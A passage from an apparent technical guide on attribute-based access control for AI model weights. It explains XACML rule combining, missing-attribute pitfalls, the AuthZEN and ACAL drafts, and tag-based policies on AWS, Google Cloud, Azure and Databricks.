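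Location is only as reliable as its source. A position inferred from an IP address is easy to fake. A request that arrives over a cable inside a guarded room is much better evidence of location, if the network has no other entrance. The SL5 draft relies on this kind of evidence. Its protected network has no outside connections or wireless devices, and people reach it only from physically secured areas. Hu and colleagues suggest confidence scores for attributes. With scores of this kind, a rule could accept the guarded room as a location for level 4 and ignore a position inferred from an IP address.

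Time of day is easy to check but is a weak basis for access decisions at an AI developer, because training runs can fail at night, staff work across time zones, and an agent may test checkpoints until morning. A time limit set for a specific task, such as access until 06:00 for one approved evaluation, suits this work better than a restriction to office hours.

Behavioural risk scores combine many weak signals. One common signal is "impossible travel", where the same account appears in two distant places within a short time. An agent can trigger a false alarm if it runs in a US data centre under the login of a researcher who is working in London. Giving the agent its own identity prevents this false alarm.

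Even an accurate score produces many false refusals when attacks are rare. Suppose 200 staff make 10,000 requests a day, one of which comes from an attacker, and the score catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests. It would flag about 100 legitimate requests a day, and fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. If the PDP refused every flagged request, staff would soon press for exemptions. A better response to a high score is to ask for a hardware security key again, or to allow queries to the model but block downloads. Refusal makes more sense for rare actions such as exporting a level 4 checkpoint, because a 1% error rate would block very few legitimate requests.

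### False refusals and the emergency route

Access rules based on strong attributes can also lock out legitimate users. Osborn and colleagues traced many of Google's lockouts to ordinary record-keeping problems, such as typing errors, swapped serial numbers and parts moved between machines during repairs. They warn that mismatched data on a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of their applications. To catch such faults early, Google runs artificial device records through the system and checks that each one gets the expected tier.

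Google also grants exceptions, each with a named owner and an expiry date that software enforces. These exceptions made it harder to explain why a device was refused access, so Google built a tool that traces why a device was placed in its tier and suggests a fix. An employee whose laptop is in the wrong tier can sometimes run the tool from a phone that still has access.

A failure of the whole system is more serious, because it can lock out the people who would fix it. Google's recovery procedure depends on as few other systems as possible. A very small group of maintainers can replay the log of inventory changes to restore the last good set of device records, and push narrow changes to the access policy so that repairs can begin. The procedure mostly restores the normal checks instead of switching them off, so it is less useful to an attacker who causes an outage on purpose.

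An AI developer needs a similar route for a training run that is failing while the PDP is down. Engineers can often save the run by restarting a job or moving it to other servers, and neither task requires a person to read the weights. The emergency permission can therefore cover only those actions on one named run, expire after an hour and alert the security team as soon as anyone uses it. If the work touches the weights of a covered model, the SL5 draft's two-person rule would require a SenL-5 custodian to be one of the approvers. The developer would have to keep custodians on call at night and give them credentials that work during a login service outage.

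## How XACML turns attributes into a decision

The policy decision point (PDP) uses labels, clearances and device reports to decide on each access request. XACML, the policy language that OASIS first ratified in 2003, defines how it does this, including what happens when a value is missing or two rules conflict. The current standard is *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017).

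### One request, from the PEP to the PDP and back

When a researcher's program asks a storage service for an Atlas checkpoint, the request takes this path:

1. The policy enforcement point (PEP) in the storage service holds the request and asks for a decision.
2. A component called the context handler converts the PEP's question into XACML's standard form, which sorts attributes into categories such as subject, resource, action and environment.
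3. The PDP finds the policies that apply to reading a checkpoint and starts evaluating their rules.
4. If a rule needs a value that the PEP didn't send, such as the researcher's clearance, the context handler gets it from a policy information point.
5. The PDP combines the results of the rules into one decision. It may attach obligations, which are tasks for the PEP, such as writing a log entry.
6. The context handler translates the decision back into the PEP's own format, and the PEP releases the file or refuses.

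Each attribute reaches the PDP as a "bag", an unordered collection of values that may contain duplicates or be empty. A researcher on two projects has the bag {atlas, borealis}. Once the PDP has tested a bag, its contents must stay fixed until the decision is complete. This rule applies to each bag separately, so a decision can still mix old and new attributes, which NIST warns about.

XACML doesn't protect the messages between the PEP and PDP. An attacker on the network could record a Permit and replay it in answer to a later request. OASIS points out that encryption doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can resend the message without decrypting it. The PEP and PDP therefore have to authenticate each other and reject old messages.

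### Two rules for reading a checkpoint

Real XACML is long, so here is a small policy in pseudocode:

```
policy checkpoint-read
  target:   resource.type = checkpoint  and  action = read
  combine:  deny-overrides

  rule R1: permit if
            one(subject.clearance) >= one(resource.level)
       and  resource.categories is a subset of subject.categories

  rule R2: deny if
            one(resource.level) >= 3
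       and  device.status includes "non-compliant"
```

Here "one" stands for an XACML function that returns the only value in a bag and produces an error if the bag is empty or has more than one value. "Includes" checks whether the bag contains a given value, comparing whole values.

The target limits the policy to certain requests, in this case reads of checkpoints. It can compare an attribute only with a fixed value, such as "read". R1 compares two attributes, clearance and level, so that test goes in the rule's condition. A rule has a condition and an effect, either permit or deny, and may have its own target. A policy is a group of rules with a target and a combining algorithm, the procedure that turns the rules' results into one. Policies can be grouped into policy sets, which have their own combining algorithms.

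Evaluating a rule gives one of four results:

- **Permit**: the condition is true and the effect is permit.
- **Deny**: the condition is true and the effect is deny.
- **NotApplicable**: the target doesn't match, or the condition is false.
- **Indeterminate**: an error, such as a missing value, prevented the evaluation.

A rule doesn't apply when its condition is false. If the researcher's clearance is too low, R1 returns NotApplicable rather than Deny, and another rule could still permit the read.

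XACML also records what a failed rule might have returned. R2 can only deny, so an error in it gives Indeterminate{D}. An error in R1, which can only permit, gives Indeterminate{P}. A policy that could have returned either Permit or Deny gives Indeterminate{DP}. The PDP uses these letters when combining results and drops them from its final answer.

Deny-overrides works down this list and stops at the first line that fits:

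1. If any rule gives Deny, the result is Deny.
2. If any result is Indeterminate{DP}, so is the combined result.
3. If there is an Indeterminate{D} as well as a Permit or an Indeterminate{P}, the result is Indeterminate{DP}.
4. If there is an Indeterminate{D}, the result is Indeterminate{D}.
5. If any rule gives Permit, the result is Permit.
6. If there is an Indeterminate{P}, the result is Indeterminate{P}.
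7. Otherwise the result is NotApplicable.

### Four requests for the same checkpoint

The researcher has clearance 3 and the categories {atlas, borealis}. The checkpoint's label is (3, {atlas}). Only the device differs between requests.

With a compliant device, R1 gives Permit. R2's condition is false, so R2 gives NotApplicable, and the policy's result is Permit.

With a non-compliant device, R1 still gives Permit, but R2 gives Deny. Deny has priority, so the result is Deny.

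The third request arrives while the device-management service is down, so the PDP can't find out the device's status. In XACML, a rule's writer can mark an attribute as required with the MustBePresent setting. If the status is required, its absence is an error and R2 gives Indeterminate{D}. The answer should be Permit if the device is compliant, because R2 then doesn't apply, and Deny if it isn't. The policy therefore gives Indeterminate{DP}, and the PDP sends the PEP a plain Indeterminate.

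The outcome now depends on how someone built the PEP. XACML describes three kinds:

| Kind of PEP | Response to Indeterminate or NotApplicable |
|---|---|
| Deny-biased | Refuses access |
| Permit-biased | Allows access |
| Base | Undefined |

A permit-biased PEP would release level 3 checkpoints to any device during an outage. PEPs that guard weights should be deny-biased.

The PDP can return the name of a missing attribute, and the PEP can then resend the request with its value. This is useful when the PEP omitted the value by mistake. OASIS advises naming missing attributes only where that won't compromise security, since an attacker could learn from the name what to forge.

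In the fourth request the status is missing again, but this time the rule doesn't mark it as required. The PDP gets an empty bag instead of an error. What happens next depends on how the second line of R2 expresses "non-compliant":

| Second line of R2 | Test on an empty bag | R2 | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| device.status includes "non-compliant" | False | NotApplicable | Permit |
| not (device.status includes "compliant") | True | Deny | Deny |
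| one(device.status) = "non-compliant" | Error | Indeterminate{D} | Indeterminate{DP} |

All three versions give the same answer when the device has exactly one status, compliant or non-compliant, so testing only those two cases would not reveal the difference. The first version is the dangerous one because it releases the checkpoint to a device that nobody has measured.

The second version has a weakness of its own. If two management systems disagree, the bag may hold both "compliant" and "non-compliant". The second version finds "compliant" and doesn't deny. A safer rule covers both problems:

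```
  rule R2: deny if
            one(resource.level) >= 3
       and  ( device.status includes "non-compliant"
              or  not (device.status includes "compliant") )
```

"Includes" also has to mean the function that compares whole values. XACML also has a function that searches for text inside a string. If the second version in the table used that function, it would treat every non-compliant device as compliant, because "non-compliant" contains "compliant".

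OASIS recommends avoiding negative rules, which depend on a test not being true, where possible. In one of its examples, a policy permits access unless the subject is a credit risk. If the PDP can't find out whether someone is a credit risk, that person may get access. In another, a policy lets everyone in an engineering department except secretaries change source code. The department then merges with one that calls its secretaries "administrative assistants", and those assistants can change the code. An AI developer that denies users with team = training access to held-out test questions would have the same problem after buying a company whose training team is called "pretraining".

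The compliance test could go into R1 instead, as another condition. If posture were missing, R1 would then not apply, and a deny-biased PEP would refuse access. But the test would cover only reads that R1 permits. If another team later adds a rule R3 that permits reads for model testing, R3 won't check the device unless its writer remembers to include the test. R2 checks the device whichever rule permits the read, which is a good reason to keep it despite the general advice.

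### Missing labels

R1 treats the two parts of a sensitivity label differently. Everyone passes the category test for a checkpoint with no recorded categories, because the empty set is a subset of every set.

A missing level is safer. R1 needs exactly one number to compare with the clearance, so an empty bag causes an error whether or not the level is marked as required. R1 then returns Indeterminate{P}, and a deny-biased PEP denies access. Two conflicting levels also cause an error, as do two matching ones, because a bag keeps duplicates and {3, 3} holds two values. A developer that gets levels from both a storage tag and a model registry would have to remove the duplicates before R1 is evaluated.

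An explicit value such as "none" works in XACML only if the policy marks the categories as required, so that their absence is an error too. Every subject also needs "none" among their own categories to pass the subset test.

The target can also fail to match. If a checkpoint has lost the attribute type = checkpoint, and the target doesn't mark it as required, the whole policy returns NotApplicable. Neither R1's permission nor R2's restriction then applies, so a broad policy written for ordinary files could release the checkpoint to a non-compliant device. A developer can avoid this by having the storage service set the type, or by applying R2 to everything in the store.

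### Other combining algorithms

The same rule results can lead to different decisions under different combining algorithms. In this table, R2 has its original wording and marks the device status as required. The first-applicable algorithm takes the rules in order, starting here with R1, and returns the first result other than NotApplicable. Deny-unless-permit returns Permit if any rule does, and Deny otherwise.

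| Request | R1 | R2 | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable | Deny-unless-permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions met | Permit | NotApplicable | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Non-compliant device | Permit | Deny | Deny | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Device status missing | Permit | Indeterminate{D} | Indeterminate{DP} | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Clearance too low, compliant device | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | Deny |
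| Level missing, non-compliant device | Indeterminate{P} | Indeterminate{D} | Indeterminate{DP} | Indeterminate{DP} | Indeterminate | Deny |

Only deny-overrides enforces R2 in the second row. First-applicable would too if R2 came first, and it would then also give Indeterminate in the third row. The safety of a first-applicable policy therefore depends on the order of its rules, so an engineer who adds a permit rule at the top could remove a protection without editing the rule that provides it.

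Despite its cautious name, "deny-unless-permit" ignores R2 when applied directly to these two rules. Once R1 returns Permit, R2 cannot change the decision. OASIS describes the algorithm as one for cases where permission should have priority, and recommends it mainly for the top level of a policy structure, where it guarantees a definite Permit or Deny.

There it works well:

```
outer policy set            combine: deny-unless-permit
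  inner policy set          combine: deny-overrides
    checkpoint-read         combine: deny-overrides
    all other policies
```

The inner set resolves disagreements in favour of Deny. The outer set then turns everything except a Permit into a Deny, so every row in the table except the first ends in refusal, whatever kind of PEP receives the answer. The outer set must have only one child, because a Permit from a second policy beside the inner set would override R2's Deny.

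The outer layer also hides the cause of a refusal. An engineer whose device has no recorded status gets the same Deny as one whose device is non-compliant, and the PEP no longer receives the Indeterminate result that would prompt it to supply the missing value. The PDP's log should therefore record the inner result.

The opposite algorithm, permit-unless-deny, returns Permit unless some rule gives Deny. It would release the checkpoint in every row except the second, even to the researcher whose clearance is too low, so it is unsuitable for a policy for weights.

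### Obligations

A Permit can come with conditions for the PEP. R1 might carry this one:

```
  on permit, the PEP must:  log(subject.id, resource.id, time)
```

The PEP may release the checkpoint only if it understands the obligation and can and will carry it out. If the log service is down, the PEP has to refuse the request. XACML also has "advice", which a PEP can safely ignore. A developer that wants a reliable record of reads therefore has to use an obligation.

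OASIS doesn't define any standard obligations, so policy writers and PEP developers must agree on what "log" means. The storage service must be able to write log entries before the policy starts requiring them. Otherwise, the PEP has to refuse every read that R1 permits.

Obligations reach the PEP only when they match the final decision. If R1 gives Permit but R2 gives Deny and the final decision is Deny, the PEP does not receive R1's logging obligation. An obligation to log refusals belongs on the outermost policy set, because on the inner set it would be lost whenever the inner result was Indeterminate and the outer set turned that result into a refusal.

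The combining algorithm can also affect obligations. Suppose R1 requires a log entry and R3, the rule for model testers, doesn't. Under permit-overrides, the PDP can evaluate the rules in any order and stop at the first Permit, so access by a researcher who qualifies under both rules might or might not be logged. Under deny-overrides, the PDP has to check every rule before it can return Permit, so that researcher's Permit always includes the logging obligation.

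A second approver is harder to handle. An obligation could require the PEP to get a colleague's approval before releasing the checkpoint. But the approval may take hours, and the PDP based its Permit on the researcher's attributes that morning. If the researcher leaves Atlas at noon and the colleague approves at 14:00, the PEP would release the checkpoint to someone who no longer works on the project.

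It is better to make the approval an attribute that the PDP checks when it makes the decision. XACML allows a request to have several subjects in separate categories, so a rule can test the approver as well as the requester:

```
            one(approver.clearance) >= one(resource.level)
       and  one(approver.id) is not one(subject.id)
```

The second line prevents people from approving their own requests. OASIS has also approved a companion XACML 3.0 specification on separation of duties, the principle that no single person should control every step of a sensitive task.

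### Complaints about the language

Critics of XACML mainly complain that simple rules take a great deal of text to express and that parts of the standard define behaviour in ambiguous prose.

XACML policies are long partly because of the XML syntax and partly because of the names. To select deny-overrides for a policy's rules, XACML 3.0 requires a 68-character identifier. Each attribute in a condition also needs its category, identifier and data type, and each function has its own long name. In all this text, a reviewer has to find the one line that determines whether a missing device status means Permit or Deny.

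ALFA, the Abbreviated Language for Authorization, is a shorter way to write XACML policies. Its syntax looks much like the pseudocode above, and software translates it into XACML. ALFA policies are easier to review, but they behave exactly as the resulting XACML does, so any ambiguity in the XACML standard remains.

R2 shows how that ambiguity can affect a decision. Suppose its writer had put the device test first and marked the status as required, and a researcher asks for a level 2 checkpoint from a device with no recorded status. The first part of the "and" is an error and the second, level >= 3, is false. Under the standard's general rule, a function returns an error if any argument is an error, unless the standard specifies otherwise. The standard also says that "and" returns false if any argument is false, which could reasonably be read either as an exception to the general rule or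 as subject to it. If it is an exception, R2 doesn't apply and the researcher gets the file. Otherwise, R2 gives Indeterminate{D} and a deny-biased PEP refuses.

Two PDP products could therefore give different answers to the same request. The policy above avoids this by putting the level test first, because "and" stops at the first false argument, without evaluating the device test.

The standard is also inconsistent about PEPs. A note in its security advice states that a PEP must deny access unless it receives an explicit Permit, and cites the section on PEPs as the reason. But that section describes the permit-biased PEP, which grants access unless it receives an explicit Deny. The security advice isn't binding, so a permit-biased PEP still conforms, but a buyer who reads only the note would expect every XACML product to deny access on an error.

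Researchers have responded with formal semantics, mathematical definitions that give exactly one result for each combination of inputs. The reasoning about the third request did this informally by listing what each failed rule might have returned, combining every possibility, and seeing which decisions remained. A formal definition also makes automated policy checking possible. But it can't settle an ambiguity by itself, because whoever formalises "and" has to choose a reading, and a vendor may have chosen the other one. The standard avoids most of this problem for combining algorithms by making its pseudocode binding and its English descriptions only informative.

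### XACML 4.0 and ACAL

In February 2026 OASIS published drafts that separate the meaning of a policy from the format it is written in. *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026) defines the rules, results and algorithms without tying them to a file format. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026) is now just the XML form of ACAL, and *JSON Representation of ACAL Version 1.0 (JACAL)* (2026) provides a form in JSON, a text format for data.

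The new core is simpler. It merges policies and policy sets, removes targets from individual rules, and allows short names such as "deny-overrides" instead of the long identifiers. A policy's target can now use the same kinds of tests as a rule's condition. Obligations and advice become two types of "notice". The pseudocode for the four algorithms in the table is unchanged, so the checkpoint policy would give the same results.

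Changing a policy's format doesn't shorten it much by itself. OASIS gives an example policy with one rule, which lets anyone with an email address at a certain company do anything. It takes about 25 lines in XML and about 35 in JSON, many of which contain only brackets.

Two of the changes could weaken a policy converted by hand. ACAL makes the "required" setting optional, with "not required" as the default. Leaving it out of the original R2 would produce the Permit from the fourth request, with no error about the missing status.

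The other change reverses the order of the arguments in 14 functions. Suppose a deny rule blocks contractors from files whose path starts with "/weights/frontier/". If an engineer copies the test into ACAL without swapping the arguments, the rule will check whether "/weights/frontier/" starts with the file's full path. That is false for every file in the folder, so the rule stops applying. The PDP won't report an error, because both arguments are still strings. A developer that moves to ACAL should run the old and new versions of each policy on the same requests, including requests with missing values, and compare the answers.

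These documents are still at the first committee draft, and XACML 3.0 remains the finished standard. According to OASIS's *Minutes for 17 February 2026 TC Meeting* (2026), the committee's three voting members all attended, approved the documents unanimously, and sent them for a 30-day public review. A committee this small can agree quickly, but three is few people to support a language that a developer might rely on for years.

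### AuthZEN: a common message between PEP and PDP

A developer may have PEPs from several vendors and want them all to use one PDP. The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group has standardised the messages between them and left the policy language open. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define a request with a subject, an action, a resource and an optional context. For the Atlas checkpoint it might be:

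```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "user", "id": "researcher-417" },
  "action":   { "name": "read" },
  "resource": { "type": "checkpoint", "id": "atlas-90000" },
  "context":  { "device_id": "laptop-2281" }
}
```

A successful evaluation returns either "decision": true or "decision": false, whether the PDP uses XACML, ALFA or a vendor's own language. Errors in an individual evaluation default to false, so the third request is refused and a PEP cannot treat Indeterminate as a permit. A PEP can also send many requests in one message, so an agent that needs 20 checkpoints can find out in one exchange which of them it may read.

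The PEP can also send attributes such as a department or an IP address, and Gazitt and colleagues note that many PDPs rely on it for all the attributes they need. This is risky for weights, because if the PEP supplies the researcher's clearance, anyone who takes over the PEP can raise that clearance. In the example, the PEP sends only identifiers, and the PDP can look up the clearance, label and device status in trusted sources.

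AuthZEN is less strict than XACML about obligations. A PDP can put them in an optional field of its answer, but the specification leaves their meaning to each implementation. A PEP that can't interpret the field may reject the request but isn't required to. If a PEP can't write a required log entry, XACML requires it to refuse access, but under AuthZEN it could release the checkpoint anyway. A developer should therefore require in its contracts and tests that PEPs refuse access when they don't recognise an obligation.

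A draft extension offers an answer to the problem of the second approver. As McGuinness (2026), in *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile*, describes it, the process for a checkpoint would go like this:

1. The PDP answers false, but adds that the researcher can request approval and gives a deadline for doing so.
2. The PEP submits the request to an approval service, with evidence that ties it to the original refusal.
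3. The service returns a reference number that the PEP can use to check progress.
4. A colleague approves.
5. The PEP asks the PDP again, and the PDP makes a new decision from current attributes.

The last step solves the noon problem because the PDP refuses the request, despite the approval, if the researcher has left Atlas in the meantime. The reference number also remains valid after a restart, so an overnight agent can save it, stop, and continue in the morning from a new process. McGuinness forbids automated PEPs from inventing information that the approval form requires, but the protocol can't enforce this, so the approver still has to check any justification an agent supplies.

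The extension deals only with missing permission, so it doesn't help when facts are missing. If the device-management service is down, a colleague's approval doesn't show whether the laptop is compliant, so R2 should still deny. The draft also doesn't specify how approvers find and handle requests, so each company needs its own system for that.

Members approved the main AuthZEN specification as final by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions, according to OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026). A Dutch government profile, Logius' *NLgov Profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0*, adapts it for public bodies, which suggests interest but doesn't show how many of them use it. In June 2026, the approval extension became a working-group draft, as did a profile for checking permission when an AI agent calls a tool through the Model Context Protocol,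 a common standard for connecting models to tools (OpenID Foundation, 2026). Guidance on moving from XACML to AuthZEN was less advanced. In January the working group was still looking for volunteers to review its first text, according to meeting notes from the OpenID Foundation (2026). Until that guidance is ready, a developer that connects an XACML PDP to AuthZEN PEPs has to decide how to translate XACML's four results into AuthZEN's two, and should send true only for a Permit whose obligations the PEP can carry out.

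## Tag-based policies in cloud storage and machine-learning platforms

Cloud providers build a simpler form of attribute-based access control into their storage and machine-learning services. Administrators attach tags, such as project = atlas, to people and resources, and write rules that test those tags. The provider runs the policy decision point (PDP) and the enforcement points, so an AI developer doesn't have to build either. But the developer is limited to the provider's rule language, which often can do little more than check whether two pieces of text are equal.

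### A tag policy on AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls the subject a "principal". It is usually a role, which people and programs take on for a session and which has its own permissions. AWS's *Using tags in IAM permission policies* lists four things that a rule can test:

| Condition key | What it reads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| aws:PrincipalTag | A tag on the user or role making the request | clearance = 3 |
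| aws:ResourceTag | A tag on the thing requested | level = 3 |
| aws:RequestTag | A tag that the request would set | A new bucket with project = atlas |
| aws:TagKeys | Only the names of the tags in the request | Does this request try to set "level"? |

Principal and resource tags decide who can read a file. Request tags and tag keys control who can change the tags themselves.

Suppose the Atlas checkpoints are in S3, AWS's storage service, which keeps files ("objects") in containers called buckets. Their bucket has the tags project = atlas and level = 3. This policy lets people with clearance 3 read from it:

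```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": { "StringEquals": {
      "aws:PrincipalTag/clearance": "3",
      "aws:ResourceTag/level": ["1", "2", "3"],
      "aws:ResourceTag/project": "${aws:PrincipalTag/project}"
    }}
  }]
}
```

All three lines of the condition must be true, and a list in square brackets matches any one of its values. The text in `${...}` is a variable that AWS replaces with the requester's own project when the request arrives, so one policy serves every project. Variables work only with the version date shown. Without it, according to AWS's *IAM policy elements*, AWS treats the variable as ordinary text, so this rule would match only a project with that exact text as its name.

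AWS refuses a request unless some statement allows it, and a Deny overrides any Allow. A tag test in an Allow therefore limits only that Allow. If an older policy lets the same role read everything in S3, the researcher can open every checkpoint, whatever its tags. Adding a Deny closes this gap, but its wording matters when a tag is missing. The rules in AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* lead to these results:

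| Statement | Result when the tag is missing |
|---|---|
| Allow if the tag equals a value | The Allow doesn't apply, so access needs another Allow |
| Deny if the tag equals a value | The Deny doesn't apply, so the restriction disappears |
| Deny if the tag doesn't equal a value | The Deny applies, so AWS refuses |

A rule that denies contractors access to level 4 buckets would not apply to a bucket that had lost its level tag, just as the XACML rule for non-compliant devices failed when the device had no status. Denying contractors access to every bucket except those tagged level 1 to 3 is safer.

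### Bucket tags and object tags

For years S3 could not use a bucket's tags to control access. deGraaf (2023) reported partial support for objects and none for buckets in *Introduction to AWS Attribute-Based Access Control*, a guide from the security firm NCC Group. AWS added bucket support in November 2025 and announced it in *Introducing attribute-based access control for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets*.

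Attribute-based access control is off by default for S3 general purpose buckets and has to be switched on for each one. After that, the older commands for adding and deleting bucket tags stop working, according to AWS's *Enabling ABAC in general purpose buckets*, so a training script that uses them will fail. Tags already on the bucket also start to count in access decisions. AWS advises reviewing these tags first, since a team may have added them years ago to split the cloud bill. Using different tag names for billing and access would keep the finance team's edits to billing tags from changing who can read weights.

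Anyone with permission to turn the feature on can also turn it off. S3 then ignores the bucket's tags, as if they were missing. The Atlas policy would stop granting access, which people would notice at once. A Deny statement that applies only when a bucket tag matches would also stop blocking access, and people might not notice that.

AWS's launch example leaves out half of the comparison. The text describes a policy that gives users access when their own "environment" tag matches the bucket's, but the policy itself tests only whether the bucket's tag is "development". Which users get access depends entirely on who may assume the role that the policy is attached to. This can work, but it is closer to role-based control. If a researcher leaves the project, changing their project tag does not end their access, so someone has to remove their right to assume the role.

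Two sample policies in AWS's *Using tags with S3 general purpose buckets* have similar problems. One is supposed to let people edit a bucket's tags only if the bucket belongs to their own project, but it doesn't check this. Another denies access to people whose project matches the bucket's, the reverse of what most developers would want. In 2023 deGraaf had already found AWS examples with a missing condition and warned that these policies "are easy to get wrong". Testing a copied policy with a user it should refuse can help catch such errors.

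A bucket tag labels everything in the bucket, while an object tag labels one file. Rules check object tags through a separate key, s3:ExistingObjectTag. Object tags allow checkpoints of different levels to share a bucket, but the developer may have to manage many tags. A 60-day run that saves a checkpoint every hour produces 1,440 checkpoints. If the training software splits each one into 100 files, the developer has to tag 144,000 objects, and retag them all if Atlas moves to level 4. With a bucket tag, the developer has to change only one tag, but a mistake in it mislabels everything in the bucket.

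deGraaf found that object tags could limit who read an object but not who overwrote or deleted it. Bucket tags fill part of this gap, since AWS's launch policy applies them to writing as well as reading.

The simplest arrangement for checkpoints is probably one bucket for each combination of project and level. Twenty projects with four levels would need 80 buckets. Each new file gets its label from the bucket where the training job saves it, so nobody can forget to label it. The regrading process lowers a checkpoint's level by moving it to another bucket.

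### Comparing a clearance with a level

AWS can't test "clearance at least level" directly. It has numeric operators, including "greater than or equal", but they don't accept variables. A rule can compare a number with a constant written in the policy, but not with the value of another tag. The developer therefore has to write out the allowed pairs:

| Clearance | Levels it can read | Number of pairs |
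|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |

That makes ten pairs, or n(n + 1)/2 for n levels. Because a condition can hold a list, the ten pairs fit into four statements, and the Atlas policy above is the one for clearance 3. This is manageable, but if someone adds "4" to the list for clearance 3, people with that clearance gain access to every level 4 bucket, and AWS will accept the change. It is better to have a program generate the four statements from one table than to edit them by hand.

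A shorter alternative is to list the permitted clearances in a tag on the resource. A level 3 bucket, for example, could have the tag readers = c3-c4. AWS's text patterns accept both wildcards and variables, so a single rule could search that tag for the requester's clearance, such as "c3". But adding a fifth level would mean retagging every bucket, and an empty clearance tag could produce a pattern that matches everything. With only four levels, the written-out version is easier to check.

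Categories are more awkward. A researcher may work on both Atlas and Borealis, but an AWS tag has only one value. ramimac.me's *The state of ABAC on AWS (in 2024)* (2024), a security blog's update of a 2020 review by Scott Piper, listed poor support for multiple tag values among the problems that had not changed. One workaround is to give each category its own tag and its own Deny:

```
deny if  resource.health = "yes"  and  subject.health is not "yes"
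```

This rule denies access to people who have no health tag, because AWS treats a missing value as "not equal". It doesn't protect a dataset that has no health tag, so another rule has to deny access in that case. The developer also has to add a statement for every restricted data source, which is the kind of upkeep that attribute-based control was meant to avoid. People who work on several projects can take on a separate role for each one and switch between them.

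Date comparisons don't accept variables either. A contractor's role can have the tag contract_end = 2027-06-30, but no rule can compare that tag with today's date, so a separate program must remove access when the contract ends. The ramimac.me review found that this also undermines an attractive design for two-person approval, in which one person adds an "exception" tag to a resource so that a second person can act on it. The tag can't be made to expire, so the exception lasts until a person or a separate program deletes it.

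AWS can also take a person's tags from the company's login service at the start of a session. Like the facts in any login token, those tags go out of date during the session.

### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud defines its tags centrally. An administrator creates the key "level" and its permitted values for the whole organisation, and other staff can attach only those values. A grant of a role can then have a condition:

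```
resource.matchTag("123456789012/level", "3")
```

The long number identifies the organisation. Buckets inherit tags from the project and folder that contain them, so setting level = 4 on a folder covers every bucket that someone later creates inside it. (Google also has "labels", which are notes for billing and searching. Access conditions can't read them, so a sensitivity label on Google Cloud has to be a tag.)

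The condition checks only the resource's tag. The grant specifies the subject, which can be a person, a group, or a set of outside users who share an attribute in their own login system. A developer would therefore make one grant for each clearance group and list the permitted levels in its condition, again giving ten pairs.

Microsoft Azure comes closer to the original Atlas rule. People have "custom security attributes" in their company's directory, files have "blob index tags", and a condition on a role assignment can compare the two. An attribute can hold several values, so a researcher on both Atlas and Borealis can match files from either project without a workaround. But blob index tags hold only text, so a developer should still write out the pairs of clearances and levels.

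An Azure condition restricts only the role assignment it belongs to. If a second assignment gives the researcher the same role without a condition, the tags don't restrict the researcher's access. They also don't restrict anyone who has the storage account's access key, because requests made with that key bypass role assignments. A developer that relies on tags should disable key access.

### Databricks: tags on the models themselves

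On AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, these rules protect the storage that holds a model, while Unity Catalog, the permission system of the Databricks platform, can apply them to the registered model itself. Its "grant policies" give a privilege on every model with a matching tag. These policies entered beta on 11 June 2026 (Microsoft, 2026) and became generally available on 31 August (Databricks, *August 2026*, 2026). They also cover services that provide models or tools, though Databricks' *ABAC GRANT policies* still lists support for agent services and skills as beta.

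A policy for level 3 models might be:

```
CREATE POLICY use_level_3
ON CATALOG research
TO `clearance-3`, `clearance-4`
GRANT EXECUTE FOR MODELS
WHEN has_tag_value('level', '3');
```

The condition can check whether a model has a tag and whether that tag has a certain value. Each policy lists the groups it applies to after "TO", so four policies, one per level, would name the same ten pairs as on AWS.

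Adding the project is harder, because a user needs to belong to only one of the listed groups to qualify. A policy for level 3 Atlas models would need a group of people who both work on Atlas and have enough clearance. Twenty projects and four clearances would require 80 groups, which is the role explosion that attributes were supposed to prevent. They could also require 80 policies, not far below the limit of 100 per catalog.

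Giving each project its own schema (folder) avoids this problem. To use a model, a person needs permission to use the schema that contains it as well as EXECUTE on the model. Grant policies can't give the schema permission, so an administrator grants it directly, and only to that project's group. The schema permission then limits access by project, and the policy limits it by level. The developer needs 20 project groups, four clearance groups and four policies. The separation between projects fails if someone grants the schema permission on the whole catalog, because every schema inherits it.

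Grant policies only add access, so a stricter policy doesn't remove EXECUTE from a researcher who already has it through a direct grant. In Databricks' *Tutorial*, an administrator has to remove the default grant on the built-in models before the tag policies restrict anyone. The command that lists grants leaves out access that comes from policies, so a reviewer has to check both the grants and the policies. Databricks has "deny policies" in beta, but they apply only to the right to manage permissions, so Databricks has no equivalent of a rule like "no level 3 models on a non-compliant device."

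A negative rule in the tutorial gives access to all models outside one excluded family. It requires that a model have a family tag and that the tag's value not be the excluded one. Without the first requirement, a model with no family tag would pass, because it doesn't have the excluded value.

The supported types include registered models but not individual model versions. If the developer registers each Atlas checkpoint as a version of one model, everyone with EXECUTE on the model can access all of them. A level 4 tag on one version wouldn't restrict it, so checkpoints with different levels have to be registered as separate models.

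Databricks released the identity and context attributes it had announced in June as a beta in August, but developers can't yet use them to control who gets a model. Identity attributes, such as a user's department, work only in rules that mask table columns. Context attributes, which can show that an application is acting for a user, work in column masks and in rules that hide rows. Databricks' *Core concepts for attribute-based access control (ABAC)* describes a function that compares a user's attribute with a resource's tag, as the project test requires, but this function also works only in column masks. A developer could use these features to hide the text of user conversations from a researcher's outside agent while still letting the researcher read it.

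| Platform | Facts about the subject | Facts about the resource | Can a rule compare the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Tags on a role, user or session | Tags on a bucket or object | Yes, as equal text |
| Google Cloud | The person or group named in the grant | Tags on a bucket, or on the project or folder above it | No |
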